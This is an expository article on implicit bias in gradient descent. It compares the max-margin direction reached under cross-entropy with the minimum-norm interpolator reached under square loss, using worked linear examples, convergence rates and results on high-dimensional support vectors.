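# Implicit bias under cross-entropy and the square loss: which zero-loss solution training selects

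## Zero-loss solutions, weight norms and the two kinds of loss

Implicit bias is the preference of a training algorithm for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, without any explicit penalty that would favour them. Training a neural network starts from initial values of its adjustable numbers, called weights, and lowers a loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels of the training examples. The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and takes a small step downhill. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights $\theta$ follow the curve $d\theta/dt = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$. A network often has more weights than training examples, and many settings of the weights can then fit the training data perfectly. Implicit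 bias matters because the loss does not distinguish between these settings, yet training still reaches a particular one.

The solution that training reaches depends partly on the loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, whereas the square loss, common in regression, can reach zero at finite weights.

### Why the choice of solution matters

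The smallest example has two weights and one training example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The input is $(1, 2)$ and the label is 1, so a perfect fit requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$. The weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac15, \tfrac25)$ all satisfy this, but on a new input $(1, 0)$ they output 1, 0 and 0.2. A set of weights whose outputs equal the training labels exactly is called an interpolator. For a linear model with $d$ weights and $n$ examples, $d > n$, the interpolators fill a flat space of dimension at least $d - n$ (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021, *Deep learning*).

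The starting point also affects which solution training selects in real networks, and the differences can be large. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the 50,000 training pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset from two starting points. One was the usual random start. For the other, they first trained the network on randomly assigned labels, using partly blanked-out copies of the same pictures, until it had memorised them. From both starts, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step) then reached 100% accuracy on the true training labels. Test accuracy was 84.8% from the random start and 56.0% from the memorising one. The memorising start led to a solution much closer to where SGD began, with the weights travelling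 about 0.2 times their final size, against 0.95 from the random start.

The memorising start is contrived. It shows that ordinary training can reach bad solutions, but gives little evidence of how often it does. When Liu and colleagues added data augmentation and an explicit penalty on large weights, the gap nearly closed (94.7% against 94.2%). *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) gives a less artificial case. Gradient descent on the full dataset, from a random start, fitted every training label and scored 76% on the test set. An adversarial start that also fitted every label scored 48%.

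There is a real dispute about how much credit the algorithm deserves. Perhaps nearly every solution that fits the data is good, and training merely picks a typical one. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, argue for this view. They suppose that a "teacher" model produces the labels without noise and that the "student" network can reproduce the teacher exactly. An interpolator drawn at random then has zero test error once the number of examples reaches

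$$(\text{number of student weights}) - (\text{dimension of the set of weights that reproduce the teacher}) + 1.$$

A deep network can reproduce a smaller teacher with many different sets of weights, so the threshold is low. In linear regression only one set of weights reproduces the teacher, so the threshold is the number of weights plus one. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the overparameterised case.

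Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, reach the opposite conclusion for linear classification. Their data are high-dimensional and Gaussian, with a fixed amount of noise and few examples per dimension. They prove that, among all directions of the weight vector that fit the training labels with a preset margin, all but an exponentially small fraction have almost the same test error. Over a large range of settings, gradient descent on the logistic loss has lower test error than this typical value, so it finds a good solution even though such solutions are very rare. They also show that the typical solution improves as the signal grows relative to the noise, which partly reconciles the two results. The algorithm's preference probably matters most when the labels are noisy or the examples are few.

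### The losses

Take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The network gives each input $x$ a number $f(x)$, and the sign of that number is the predicted class. Let $z = y f(x)$, label times output. It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the output lies further on the correct side. In terms of $z$, the losses on one example are

$$\text{exponential: } e^{-z}, \qquad \text{logistic: } \log(1 + e^{-z}), \qquad \text{square: } (f(x) - y)^2 = (z - 1)^2.$$

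The last equality holds because $y^2 = 1$. Cross-entropy handles any number of classes. The network gives a score $f_k$ to each class $k$, and if the correct class is $c$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq c} e^{-(f_c - f_k)}\Big).$$

With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, with $z$ equal to the gap between the two scores. With more classes, the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong score takes the place of $z$. The exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses all approach zero like $e^{-z}$ as $z$ grows but never reach it, and they are called exponential-type losses.

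The table gives each loss and its slope at four values of $z$. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it increases $z$ when the slope is negative and decreases $z$ when the slope is positive.

| $z$ | Exponential loss | Slope | Logistic loss | Slope | Square loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.693 | −0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.368 | −0.368 | 0.313 | −0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.135 | −0.135 | 0.127 | −0.119 | 1 | +2 |
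| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 | 81 | +18 |

At $z = 2$ the example is already on the correct side. The exponential and logistic losses keep pushing $z$ higher, while the square loss pulls it back toward 1, nine times harder at $z = 10$ than at $z = 2$. The square loss is also the same for a correct output of $z = 3$ as for a wrong one of $z = -1$, which seems odd for a classifier. The push from the exponential and logistic losses never stops, but it is about 3,000 times weaker at $z = 10$ than at $z = 2$, so late in training nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest $z$.

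Exponential-type losses therefore have no minimum at finite weights whenever perfect classification is possible. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector $w_*$ classifies every example correctly. Adding a small multiple of $w_*$ to any weights raises every $z$ and so lowers every term of the loss. As the loss goes to zero, the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) goes to infinity.

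### Two meanings of "minimum norm"

Even when the weights diverge, their length does not affect classification. Doubling every weight of a linear model doubles every output but changes no sign. Scaling the weights also preserves signs in a homogeneous network, one whose output is multiplied by $c^L$ when all its weights are multiplied by a positive number $c$. A network of $L$ layers is homogeneous if it has no bias terms (constants added inside each layer) and its units are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A linear model is the case $L = 1$.

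Since only the direction counts, the natural measure of how safely the weights classify the data is the margin, the smallest $z$ over the training set after scaling the weights to norm 1:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n y_n f(\theta; x_n)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The max-margin solution is the direction with the largest $\gamma$. It has a second description, as the smallest weights for which every example has $z \geq 1$. To see why, take any weights that classify everything correctly, let $m > 0$ be their smallest $z$, and shrink or stretch them until the smallest $z$ is exactly 1. That means dividing by $m^{1/L}$, and the norm becomes

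$$\left\| \frac{\theta}{m^{1/L}} \right\| = \left( \frac{\|\theta\|^L}{m} \right)^{1/L} = \gamma(\theta)^{-1/L}.$$

If a weight vector is scaled so that its smallest margin on the training examples is exactly 1, shrinking it further would take some example's margin below 1. It is therefore the shortest vector in its direction that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The direction in which this shortest vector has the smallest norm is also the direction with the largest margin at a fixed norm. Lyu and Li (2019) give this argument in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

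This is the source of a common shorthand, that cross-entropy "finds the minimum-norm solution". Read literally, it is wrong, because the weights that training actually produces under cross-entropy grow forever. The small weights are a rescaled stand-in that marks the direction. Under the square loss the same phrase refers to real, finite weights, the interpolator with the smallest norm. For a linear model the two problems are

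$$\text{max-margin: } \min \|w\| \text{ subject to } y_n\, w \cdot x_n \geq 1, \qquad \text{minimum-norm interpolator: } \min \|w\| \text{ subject to } y_n\, w \cdot x_n = 1.$$

The minimum-norm problems for cross-entropy and the square loss differ only in their constraints, which are inequalities for cross-entropy and equalities for the square loss. This difference can change predictions. One example has three weights and two training inputs, $(1, 1, 0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-3, 0, -1)$ with label $-1$.

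- The max-margin weights are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, with norm 0.707 and margin 1.41. They give the examples $z = 1$ and $z = 1.5$.
- The minimum-norm interpolator is $(\tfrac{4}{11}, \tfrac{7}{11}, -\tfrac{1}{11})$, with norm 0.739 and margin 1.35. Both examples have $z = 1$.

The interpolator has to reduce its output on the second example to exactly 1, which tilts the boundary. On the new input $(3, -2, 0)$ the max-margin weights output $+0.5$ and the interpolator outputs $-0.18$, so they predict different classes.

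A support vector is an example that lies on the margin of the max-margin solution. Here the first example is a support vector but the second is not. If every example were a support vector, the two solutions would be the same.

Even specialists have confused the two meanings. Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018) write in *Theory IIIb* that the normalised weights of each layer of a deep network converge "to a minimum norm solution" under exponential-type losses, which makes sense only because the weights are normalised. For linear models, they also equate the minimum-norm solution with the maximum-margin one under both kinds of loss. Under the square loss, this is true among interpolators, where the margin is 1 divided by the norm. But the minimum-norm interpolator need not have the largest margin among all classifiers, as the example shows.

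For deep networks one more term is necessary. A KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of the max-margin problem meets the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum: every example has $z \geq 1$, and

$$\theta = \sum_n \lambda_n\, y_n \nabla_\theta f(\theta; x_n), \qquad \lambda_n \geq 0, \quad \lambda_n = 0 \text{ wherever } z_n > 1.$$

In a linear model the gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ is the input $x_n$, so the KKT conditions make the weights a combination of the support vectors. In the example above, the weights are half the first input, and the second input contributes nothing. The linear problem is convex, so a KKT point is always the max-margin solution. The problem for a deep network is not convex, and a KKT point can have a smaller margin than the best available.

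### Where the question came from

Under the square loss, gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero, reaches the minimum-norm interpolator. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) credits this result to work from 1996. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) pointed out that it gave no guidance for the logistic loss and cross-entropy, which have no finite minimiser on separable data. They asked what happens to the direction of the weights as the norm diverges, and whether training still benefits from an implicit bias.

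The growth of the margin under exponential-type losses had become a leading explanation of why deep networks generalise. In *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers*, Poggio and Liao (2021) objected that it cannot account for the good classification results that others had obtained with the square loss. They noted that every interpolator has zero square loss, but interpolators differ in norm and therefore in margin, so zero square loss alone guarantees neither a large margin nor a low test error. If networks trained with the square loss classify well, something other than the value of the loss must be steering them toward interpolators with small norm.

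## A linear classifier under each loss

For a linear model trained with the square loss, the form of the gradient decides which interpolator training reaches. The model outputs $w \cdot x$ on an input $x$, and the slope of the loss, summed over the training set, is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(w) = 2\sum_n (w \cdot x_n - y_n)\, x_n .$$

The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number. Every step of gradient descent therefore lies in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such sums, so the weights' component in any direction perpendicular to all the inputs stays at its initial value.

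The example for both losses is a model with three weights and two training inputs, $(1,0,0)$ and $(2,1,0)$, both with label $+1$.

### The square loss ends at the nearest interpolator

An interpolator must satisfy $w_1 = 1$ and $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so $w_2 = -1$ and the third weight is free. The interpolators therefore form the line $(1, -1, c)$. Gradient descent never changes the third weight because both inputs are zero in the third coordinate. It ends at $(1,-1,0)$, the minimum-norm interpolator, when it starts from $(0,0,0)$, and at $(1,-1,5)$ when it starts from $(0,0,5)$.

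The general argument needs only Pythagoras. Let $w_0$ be the start, $w_\infty$ the interpolator that training reaches, and $w$ any other interpolator. Since $w$ and $w_\infty$ give the same output on every training input, $w - w_\infty$ is perpendicular to all of the inputs. The distance travelled, $w_\infty - w_0$, lies in their span. The two vectors are therefore perpendicular to each other, and

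$$\|w - w_0\|^2 = \|w - w_\infty\|^2 + \|w_\infty - w_0\|^2 .$$

Every other interpolator is farther from the initial weights than $w_\infty$, so if training starts at zero, $w_\infty$ is the interpolator with the smallest norm.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that this result holds for any loss that is zero at exactly one finite output, for any step sizes that bring the loss to zero, and for gradients computed on small random batches. If the weights start at zero, it also holds with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. Convergence is also fast. In the example, the remaining error under gradient flow eventually halves about every two units of time.

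Only the starting point still affects which solution training reaches. On the new input $(1,0,-2)$, the solution reached from zero outputs $+1$, and the one reached from $(0,0,5)$ outputs $-9$. Both fit the training data perfectly, so further training would not bring them together.

The minimum-norm interpolator, which is three times the first input minus the second, again differs from the max-margin solution, here $(1,0,0)$. Its margin is 0.71, against 1. (On high-dimensional data the two solutions often coincide.)

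### Exponential-type losses grow along the max-margin solution

On the same example the exponential loss is $e^{-w_1} + e^{-(2w_1 + w_2)}$, and gradient flow obeys

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = e^{-w_1} + 2e^{-(2w_1+w_2)}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = e^{-(2w_1+w_2)}, \qquad \frac{dw_3}{dt} = 0 .$$

The span argument applies here as well, so a third weight that starts at 5 stays at 5. The difference is that the first weight never stops growing. Once it is large, the second exponential is negligible next to the first, which leaves $dw_1/dt \approx e^{-w_1}$, and the solution of that equation is $w_1 \approx \log t$. The second weight then grows at a rate proportional to $1/t^2$. Adding up $1/t^2$ over all later times gives a finite total, so $w_2$ levels off, at $(\log 4)/3 \approx 0.46$ if it started from zero. Late in training the weights are close to

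$$w(t) \approx \log t \cdot (1,0,0) + (0,\ 0.46,\ 5).$$

The first term is the max-margin solution multiplied by $\log t$, and the second does not grow, so the direction of the weights approaches $(1,0,0)$ from any initialization.

Soudry and colleagues proved that this happens on every linearly separable dataset. For a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, a small enough fixed step size and any starting point,

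$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The exceptions are datasets in which some support vector has multiplier $\lambda_n = 0$ in the KKT conditions. There the remainder can grow, but no faster than $\log\log t$, and the limiting direction is the same.

To see why only the support vectors count, put the formula back into the loss. Write $\hat z_n = y_n \hat w \cdot x_n$ for the value of $z$ that the max-margin solution gives example $n$. The push that this example exerts on the weights is then proportional to

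$$e^{-y_n w(t) \cdot x_n} = t^{-\hat z_n} \, e^{-y_n \rho(t) \cdot x_n} .$$

A support vector has $\hat z_n = 1$, so its gradient term shrinks like $1/t$, and the sum of these terms over training grows like $\log t$, without limit. Every other example has $\hat z_n > 1$, and its terms have a finite sum. In the example the second input has $\hat z = 2$. By $t = 1000$ the exponential in its term is about 1,600 times smaller than that of the first input, and over all of training the second input contributes only 0.46 to the second weight. In the limit the direction of the weights is a combination of the support vectors alone, with non-negative coefficients. It is therefore a KKT point, which in a linear model is the max-margin solution.

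### How slowly the start stops mattering

The theorem also shows that the loss falls like $1/t$, while the distance between the normalised weights and the max-margin direction falls only like $1/\log t$. The gap between the current margin and the best one also falls like $1/\log t$ in general. Soudry and colleagues construct data on which these rates are exact. Halving an error of the form $c/\log t$ requires doubling $\log t$, which means squaring the training time.

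The table follows the example from the start $(0,0,5)$ under gradient flow on the exponential loss.

| Time $t$ | Training loss | Weights | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10$ | 0.077 | (2.6, 0.4, 5) | 62° |
| $10^3$ | 0.001 | (6.9, 0.5, 5) | 36° |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-6}$ | (13.8, 0.5, 5) | 20° |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-12}$ | (27.6, 0.5, 5) | 10° |
| $5 \times 10^{21}$ | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | (50, 0.5, 5) | 6° |

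The model classifies both training inputs correctly from the start of training, but the first weight reaches 50, ten times the third, only at $t = e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A ratio of one hundred to one would require $t$ of about $10^{217}$. The theorem's independence from the starting point therefore holds only in the limit, and a start like this one still affects the classifier at any training time a computer can reach. A start close to zero has much less effect; for example, from $(0,0,0)$ the angle is already under 4° at $t = 1000$.

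The slow change of direction explains why test accuracy can improve long after training accuracy has reached 100%. On the new input $(1,0,-2)$, the example classifier's output is $w_1 - 10$. Under cross-entropy, this turns positive only at $t \approx 22{,}000$, when the training loss is below 0.0001. Under the square loss, from the same starting weights, it never turns positive.

As the norm grows, the validation loss can rise even while the classifier improves. If the max-margin solution misclassifies even one validation example, $z$ on that example goes to minus infinity like $-\log t$, and the validation loss grows without limit. Soudry and colleagues used cross-entropy to train a convolutional network to classify CIFAR-10 images. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 while the validation error fell slightly,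 from 9.1% to 8.9%. Their theorem does not cover such a network, but the rise in the loss is what the linear theory predicts. They recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop training.

Most of the slowness comes from the vanishing gradient, and rescaling the steps removes that part. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) divided each gradient by the current loss and used step sizes of $1/\sqrt{t+1}$. They proved that the margin gap then shrinks at least as fast as $\log t/\sqrt{t}$. In the example, this brings the first weight to 50 in about 650 steps. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists faster rates for later methods, with $1/t$ for normalised gradient descent and $\log t / t^2$ for an accelerated version. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*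 (2026) proves that large fixed steps make the loss itself fall faster.

Normalisation also helped on real images, though less than the theory might suggest. Nacson and colleagues trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with gradients from the full dataset. Test error was 6.9% with normalised steps and 9.9% without. Ordinary small-batch training with momentum and weight decay (an explicit penalty on the squared norm of the weights) reached 4.45%, so test error clearly depends on more than how soon training reaches the max-margin direction.

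### Early training

The $1/\log t$ rate describes the end of training, but much of the turning happens earlier. In the table, the angle falls from 90° to 62° by $t = 10$. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) studies this early phase for the exponential and logistic losses, with small steps and inputs scaled to norm at most 1. During this phase, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction rises roughly in proportion to $\log\log t$, and a matching lower bound shows that this rate is tight.

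The theorem guarantees a cosine between the weights and the max-margin direction of only about $\gamma$ in general. The guarantee rises to about $\sqrt{\gamma}$ on favourable data, where the average of the inputs, each with its sign flipped if its label is $-1$, points almost along the max-margin direction. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\sqrt{\gamma}$ is about 0.32, an angle of about 72°. The guaranteed time is an exponential of an exponential, and the inner exponent contains a factor of at least $1/\gamma^3$, or 1,000 when $\gamma = 0.1$, so for small margins it is far longer than any training run. In Bao's simulations the weights align sooner and more closely than the theorem guarantees, and Bao lists closing that gap as an open problem. In the running example, rescaling the inputs gives $\gamma = 0.45$, and the weights reach that cosine at $t$ of about 9.

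### Why the tail of the loss matters

The max-margin result depends on the loss's tail, meaning how the loss behaves when $z$ is large, so it doesn't hold for every loss that keeps decreasing. A loss that equals $1/z$ for $z > 1$ has slope $-1/z^2$ there, so in the example the slope for an input with twice the $z$ is a quarter as large, however large the weights become. The second input therefore keeps influencing the direction of the weights, which converges to $(1, 0.15, 0)$, 9° away from the max-margin solution.

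The weights approach their limiting direction much sooner under the $1/z$ loss, because they grow like $t^{1/3}$. The first weight passes 50 at $t$ of about 29,000. The heavier tail therefore removes the influence of the starting weights within a practical training time, but the weights converge to the wrong direction if the goal is the largest margin.

Nacson and colleagues drew the boundary between the two behaviours. If the slope of the loss eventually falls faster than every power of $1/z$, and meets some technical conditions, the limit is the max-margin direction. If it falls like a power, the limit can be a different one. They also asked which tail gets to the max-margin direction fastest with a fixed step size. Among slopes of the form $\exp(-z^\nu)$ with $\nu > 0.25$, the plain exponential, $\nu = 1$, has the best guaranteed rate:

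- A lighter tail, $\nu > 1$, makes the gradient vanish sooner and the weights grow more slowly. With $\nu = 2$ the first weight in the example would reach 50 only after $t = 10^{1000}$.
- A heavier tail, $\nu < 1$, makes the weights grow faster, but the remainder $\rho(t)$ now grows as well. The rate is still $1/\log t$, with a worse constant.

This may be one reason cross-entropy is popular, although Nacson and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for why the exponential is best.

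To find how bad the direction can be under a power-law tail, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) use the regularisation path in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*. The path consists of the lowest-loss weights of norm at most $B$, as $B$ grows. They prove that for any convex, strictly decreasing loss on separable data, gradient descent and this path converge to the same direction if either converges in direction. The path's limit is easier to work out because the path involves no training algorithm.

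For a loss $z^{-b}$, there are datasets of $n$ examples on which the best margin stays constant as $n$ grows, while the margin that training finds shrinks like $n^{-1/(b+1)}$. With $b = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the margin shrinks by a factor of roughly 100. The exponent arises because one example close to the boundary must push on the weights as hard as $n$ examples far from it. Each example's push is proportional to the slope of the loss, which scales as $z^{-(b+1)}$, so the close example's $z$ must be smaller by a factor of $n^{1/(b+1)}$. Under the exponential loss, the same balance requires $e^{-z_{\text{close}}} = n\, e^{-z_{\text{far}}}$, so the two values of $z$ differ by $\log n$. This difference stays fixed as the weights grow, so it becomes negligible relative to $z$.

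Some losses have no limiting direction. Ji and colleagues construct one that switches between $e^{-z}$ and $1/z$ infinitely often, at points chosen so that the direction of the regularisation path oscillates forever.

The factor of 100 is a worst case, and it concerns only the training example with the smallest margin. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) shows that under power-law tails, gradient descent still gives any fixed fraction of the training examples less than 1 a margin within a constant factor of the best. A classifier that places 99% of its examples far from the boundary and a few close to it may still generalise well.

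A heavier tail can help with importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on rare examples by a factor $q > 1$. Under the exponential loss, $q e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \log q)}$, so the factor only shifts $z$ by a constant. This shift becomes negligible as the classifier's weights grow, so the limiting direction is the same with or without importance weights. Under a power-law loss, $q z^{-b} = (q^{-1/b} z)^{-b}$, so the factor rescales $z$, and this effect persists as the classifier's weights grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) tested this on image datasets with imbalanced groups. With importance weights, a loss with a power-law tail gave test accuracy better than or similar to that of cross-entropy in every setting. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) finds in theory that importance weights have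 a stronger effect when the power-law tail is heavier.

### More than two classes, and other optimisers

Cross-entropy with $K$ classes gives each class its own weight vector $w_k$. Soudry and colleagues prove that, for almost every separable dataset, each vector grows as $w_k(t) = \hat w_k \log t + \rho_k(t)$ with a bounded remainder. The vectors $\hat w_k$ solve

$$\min \sum_k \|w_k\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{y_n} \cdot x_n \geq w_k \cdot x_n + 1 \ \text{ for every example } n \text{ and every wrong class } k,$$

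where $y_n$ now stands for the number of the correct class. This is the max-margin problem again, with the gap between the correct score and each wrong score in the place of $z$. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the result to a model with a bias term that has its own learning rate. The bias matters in the two-class case as well. If one treats it as an extra input that always equals 1, gradient descent maximises a margin that penalises the size of the bias, and a textbook support vector machine does not penalise it.

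The choice of optimiser affects which solution training selects more than the number of classes does. Gradient descent is steepest descent with step length measured in the Euclidean norm, and other norms give other versions of steepest descent. With the exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues show that each version reaches the largest margin in its own norm, from any starting point and with any small enough step size. With the square loss, steepest descent does not in general reach the interpolator nearest to the start in its own norm. In one of their examples, which uses a norm slightly different from the Euclidean one, the end point depends on the step size, and even infinitely small steps do not lead to the nearest interpolator.

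That advantage does not hold for every optimiser. AdaGrad, which gives each weight its own step size based on its past gradients, can converge under the exponential loss to a direction that depends on the start and the step size. Gunasekar and colleagues trace this to the record of past gradients, which stays bounded, so early steps never lose their influence. For Adam, a widely used relative of AdaGrad, the direction depends on a small constant added to its formula to avoid division by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* reports earlier findings that Adam reaches the Euclidean max-margin direction with the constant, and without it maximises the margin for the max norm, which measures a vector by its largest entry in absolute value.

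In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) study how small batches affect a family of optimisers that normalise their steps, including Muon, a recent optimiser for training language models. They use multiclass cross-entropy. Without momentum, they can guarantee convergence in the worst case only when every step uses the full dataset, and they give a counterexample in which smaller batches fail even to classify the data. With momentum, they can guarantee convergence for smaller batches up to a gap in the margin, which shrinks as the batch size or the amount of momentum grows. With single-example batches and no momentum, on data they designed for the purpose, training converges to a solution fundamentally different from the full-batch one.

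## High-dimensional linear data, where both losses choose the same classifier

In the two-point example, the square loss and the exponential loss select different classifiers because the second input lies beyond the margin of the max-margin solution. Such inputs become rare when there are many more dimensions than examples. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that for Gaussian inputs with enough dimensions, every training example is a support vector with high probability, so the max-margin solution and the minimum-norm interpolator are the same.

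The logistic loss and the square loss therefore lead to the same classifier. So does the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-z)$, used in support vector machines, because the smallest weights that bring it to zero are the max-margin weights by definition. The square-loss result assumes that the weights start at zero. Under the logistic loss, the weights approach the shared direction slowly.

### A test for when the two solutions coincide

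The Gram matrix $K$ of a dataset holds the inner products of its inputs, $K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$. Suppose the inputs are linearly independent, so that $K$ is invertible. The minimum-norm interpolator $w$ lies in the span of the inputs, so $w = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ for some coefficients $\beta$. Its output on $x_i$ is the $i$-th entry of $K\beta$, so fitting the labels requires $K\beta = y$, which gives $\beta = K^{-1}y$.

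For these weights to be the max-margin solution as well, they must meet the KKT conditions. An interpolator has $z_n = 1$ everywhere, so the only condition left to check is that $w = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$ with $\lambda_n \geq 0$. Only one set of coefficients produces $w$, so $\lambda_n y_n = \beta_n$, and multiplying by $y_n$ gives $\lambda_n = y_n \beta_n$. The two solutions coincide exactly when

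$$y_n \,(K^{-1}y)_n \geq 0 \quad \text{for every example } n.$$

Muthukumar and colleagues used one direction of this test, and Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, proved both. (They require strict inequality, because they count an example as a support vector only if its coefficient is not zero.)

For the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(2,1,0)$, both with label $+1$,

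$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1}y = (3, -1).$$

The second entry is negative, so the test fails. This negative coefficient lowers the output on the second input from 2 to 1. Under an exponential-type loss, each gradient step adds a positive multiple of $y_n x_n$ for each example, so training from zero can never produce a negative coefficient.

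If the second input is instead $(0,2,0)$, which is orthogonal to the first, then $K$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4 and $K^{-1}y = (1, \tfrac14)$. The test holds, and both losses select $(1, \tfrac12, 0)$. For orthogonal inputs, the $n$-th product is $1/\|x_n\|^2$ whatever the labels, so the two losses always select the same classifier.

Hsu and colleagues also give an equivalent form of the strict test that is easier to use on random data. Every example is a support vector exactly when, for each example left out, the minimum-norm interpolator of the others gives $z < 1$ on the example left out. In the original two-point example, the interpolator of the first input alone is $(1,0,0)$, which gives $z = 2$ on the second input.

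### How many dimensions it takes

The leave-one-out form leads to a quick estimate for random data. Take $n$ inputs with $d$ independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and labels that do not depend on them. Each input has squared length about $d$, while two different inputs have an inner product of size only about $\sqrt d$, so $K$ is close to $d$ times the identity. The interpolator of the other examples is then roughly $\frac1d \sum_j y_j x_j$. On the example left out, $z$ is a sum of about $n$ random terms of size $1/\sqrt d$, which behaves like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sqrt{n/d}$. The largest of $n$ such numbers is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}\,\sqrt{n/d}$, and it falls below 1 when

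$$d > 2n \log n .$$

The estimate has the right constant. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that as $n$ grows, the probability that every example is a support vector tends to 1 if $d$ is any fixed percentage above $2n\log n$, and to 0 if it is any fixed percentage below. Muthukumar and colleagues had shown that $d > 10n\log n + n - 1$ is enough, and Hsu and colleagues that a fixed multiple of $n$ is too small. Ardeshir and colleagues also simulated six feature distributions, with 400 random datasets for each setting, and found the cutoff in the same place for all of them.

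For 100 examples, the threshold is about 920 features. For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, it is about 1.1 million, but each image has only 3,072 pixel values. We therefore can't expect the two losses to choose exactly the same linear classifier on raw pixels.

Below the threshold, almost all the examples can still lie on the margin. Hsu and colleagues quote an older formula from statistical physics for the case where $d$ is a large fixed multiple of $n$. According to this formula, all but about 0.2% of the examples lie on the margin at $d = 10n$. The two solutions then differ, but probably not by much.

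Real features do not all vary equally, and what counts is an effective dimension. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the variances of the features. Hsu and colleagues use two measures,

$$d_2 = \frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}, \qquad d_\infty = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j}{\max_j \lambda_j},$$

both equal to $d$ when all the variances are the same. One feature of variance 100 together with 9,900 features of variance 1 gives $d_2 \approx 5{,}000$ but $d_\infty = 100$. Every example becomes a support vector, with high probability, when $d_2$ is much larger than $n$ and $d_\infty$ much larger than $n\log n$. Muthukumar and colleagues had needed $n^2 \log n$ and $n^{3/2}\log n$, although their condition covers every possible labelling of the inputs at once.

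Muthukumar and colleagues first noticed the coincidence in an experiment with Fourier features, the sines and cosines of a single input number. They used 32 evenly spaced training points, $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ features and labels with 10% noise, and gave frequency $k$ a weight of $1/k^m$, so that a larger $m$ favours smoother functions. For $m$ below 2 all 32 points were support vectors, and the two fitted curves were identical. Hsu and colleagues computed effective dimensions for two of the plots:

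| Support vectors | $d_2$ | $d_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 32 | 108 | 22 |
| 18 of 32 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Both cases had the same number of features, so the raw count does not determine whether the two losses choose the same classifier. Here 22 effective dimensions were enough for them to agree, although $n \log n$ is about 111. This is probably because even spacing with equal weights makes the inputs almost exactly orthogonal, whereas random inputs are only roughly orthogonal.

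These results all concern the Euclidean norm. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that when the weights are measured by the sum of their absolute values instead, the max-margin and minimum-norm solutions coincide only in much higher dimensions. Their simulations do not rule out that the required dimension grows exponentially with $n$.

### Losses without an exponential tail

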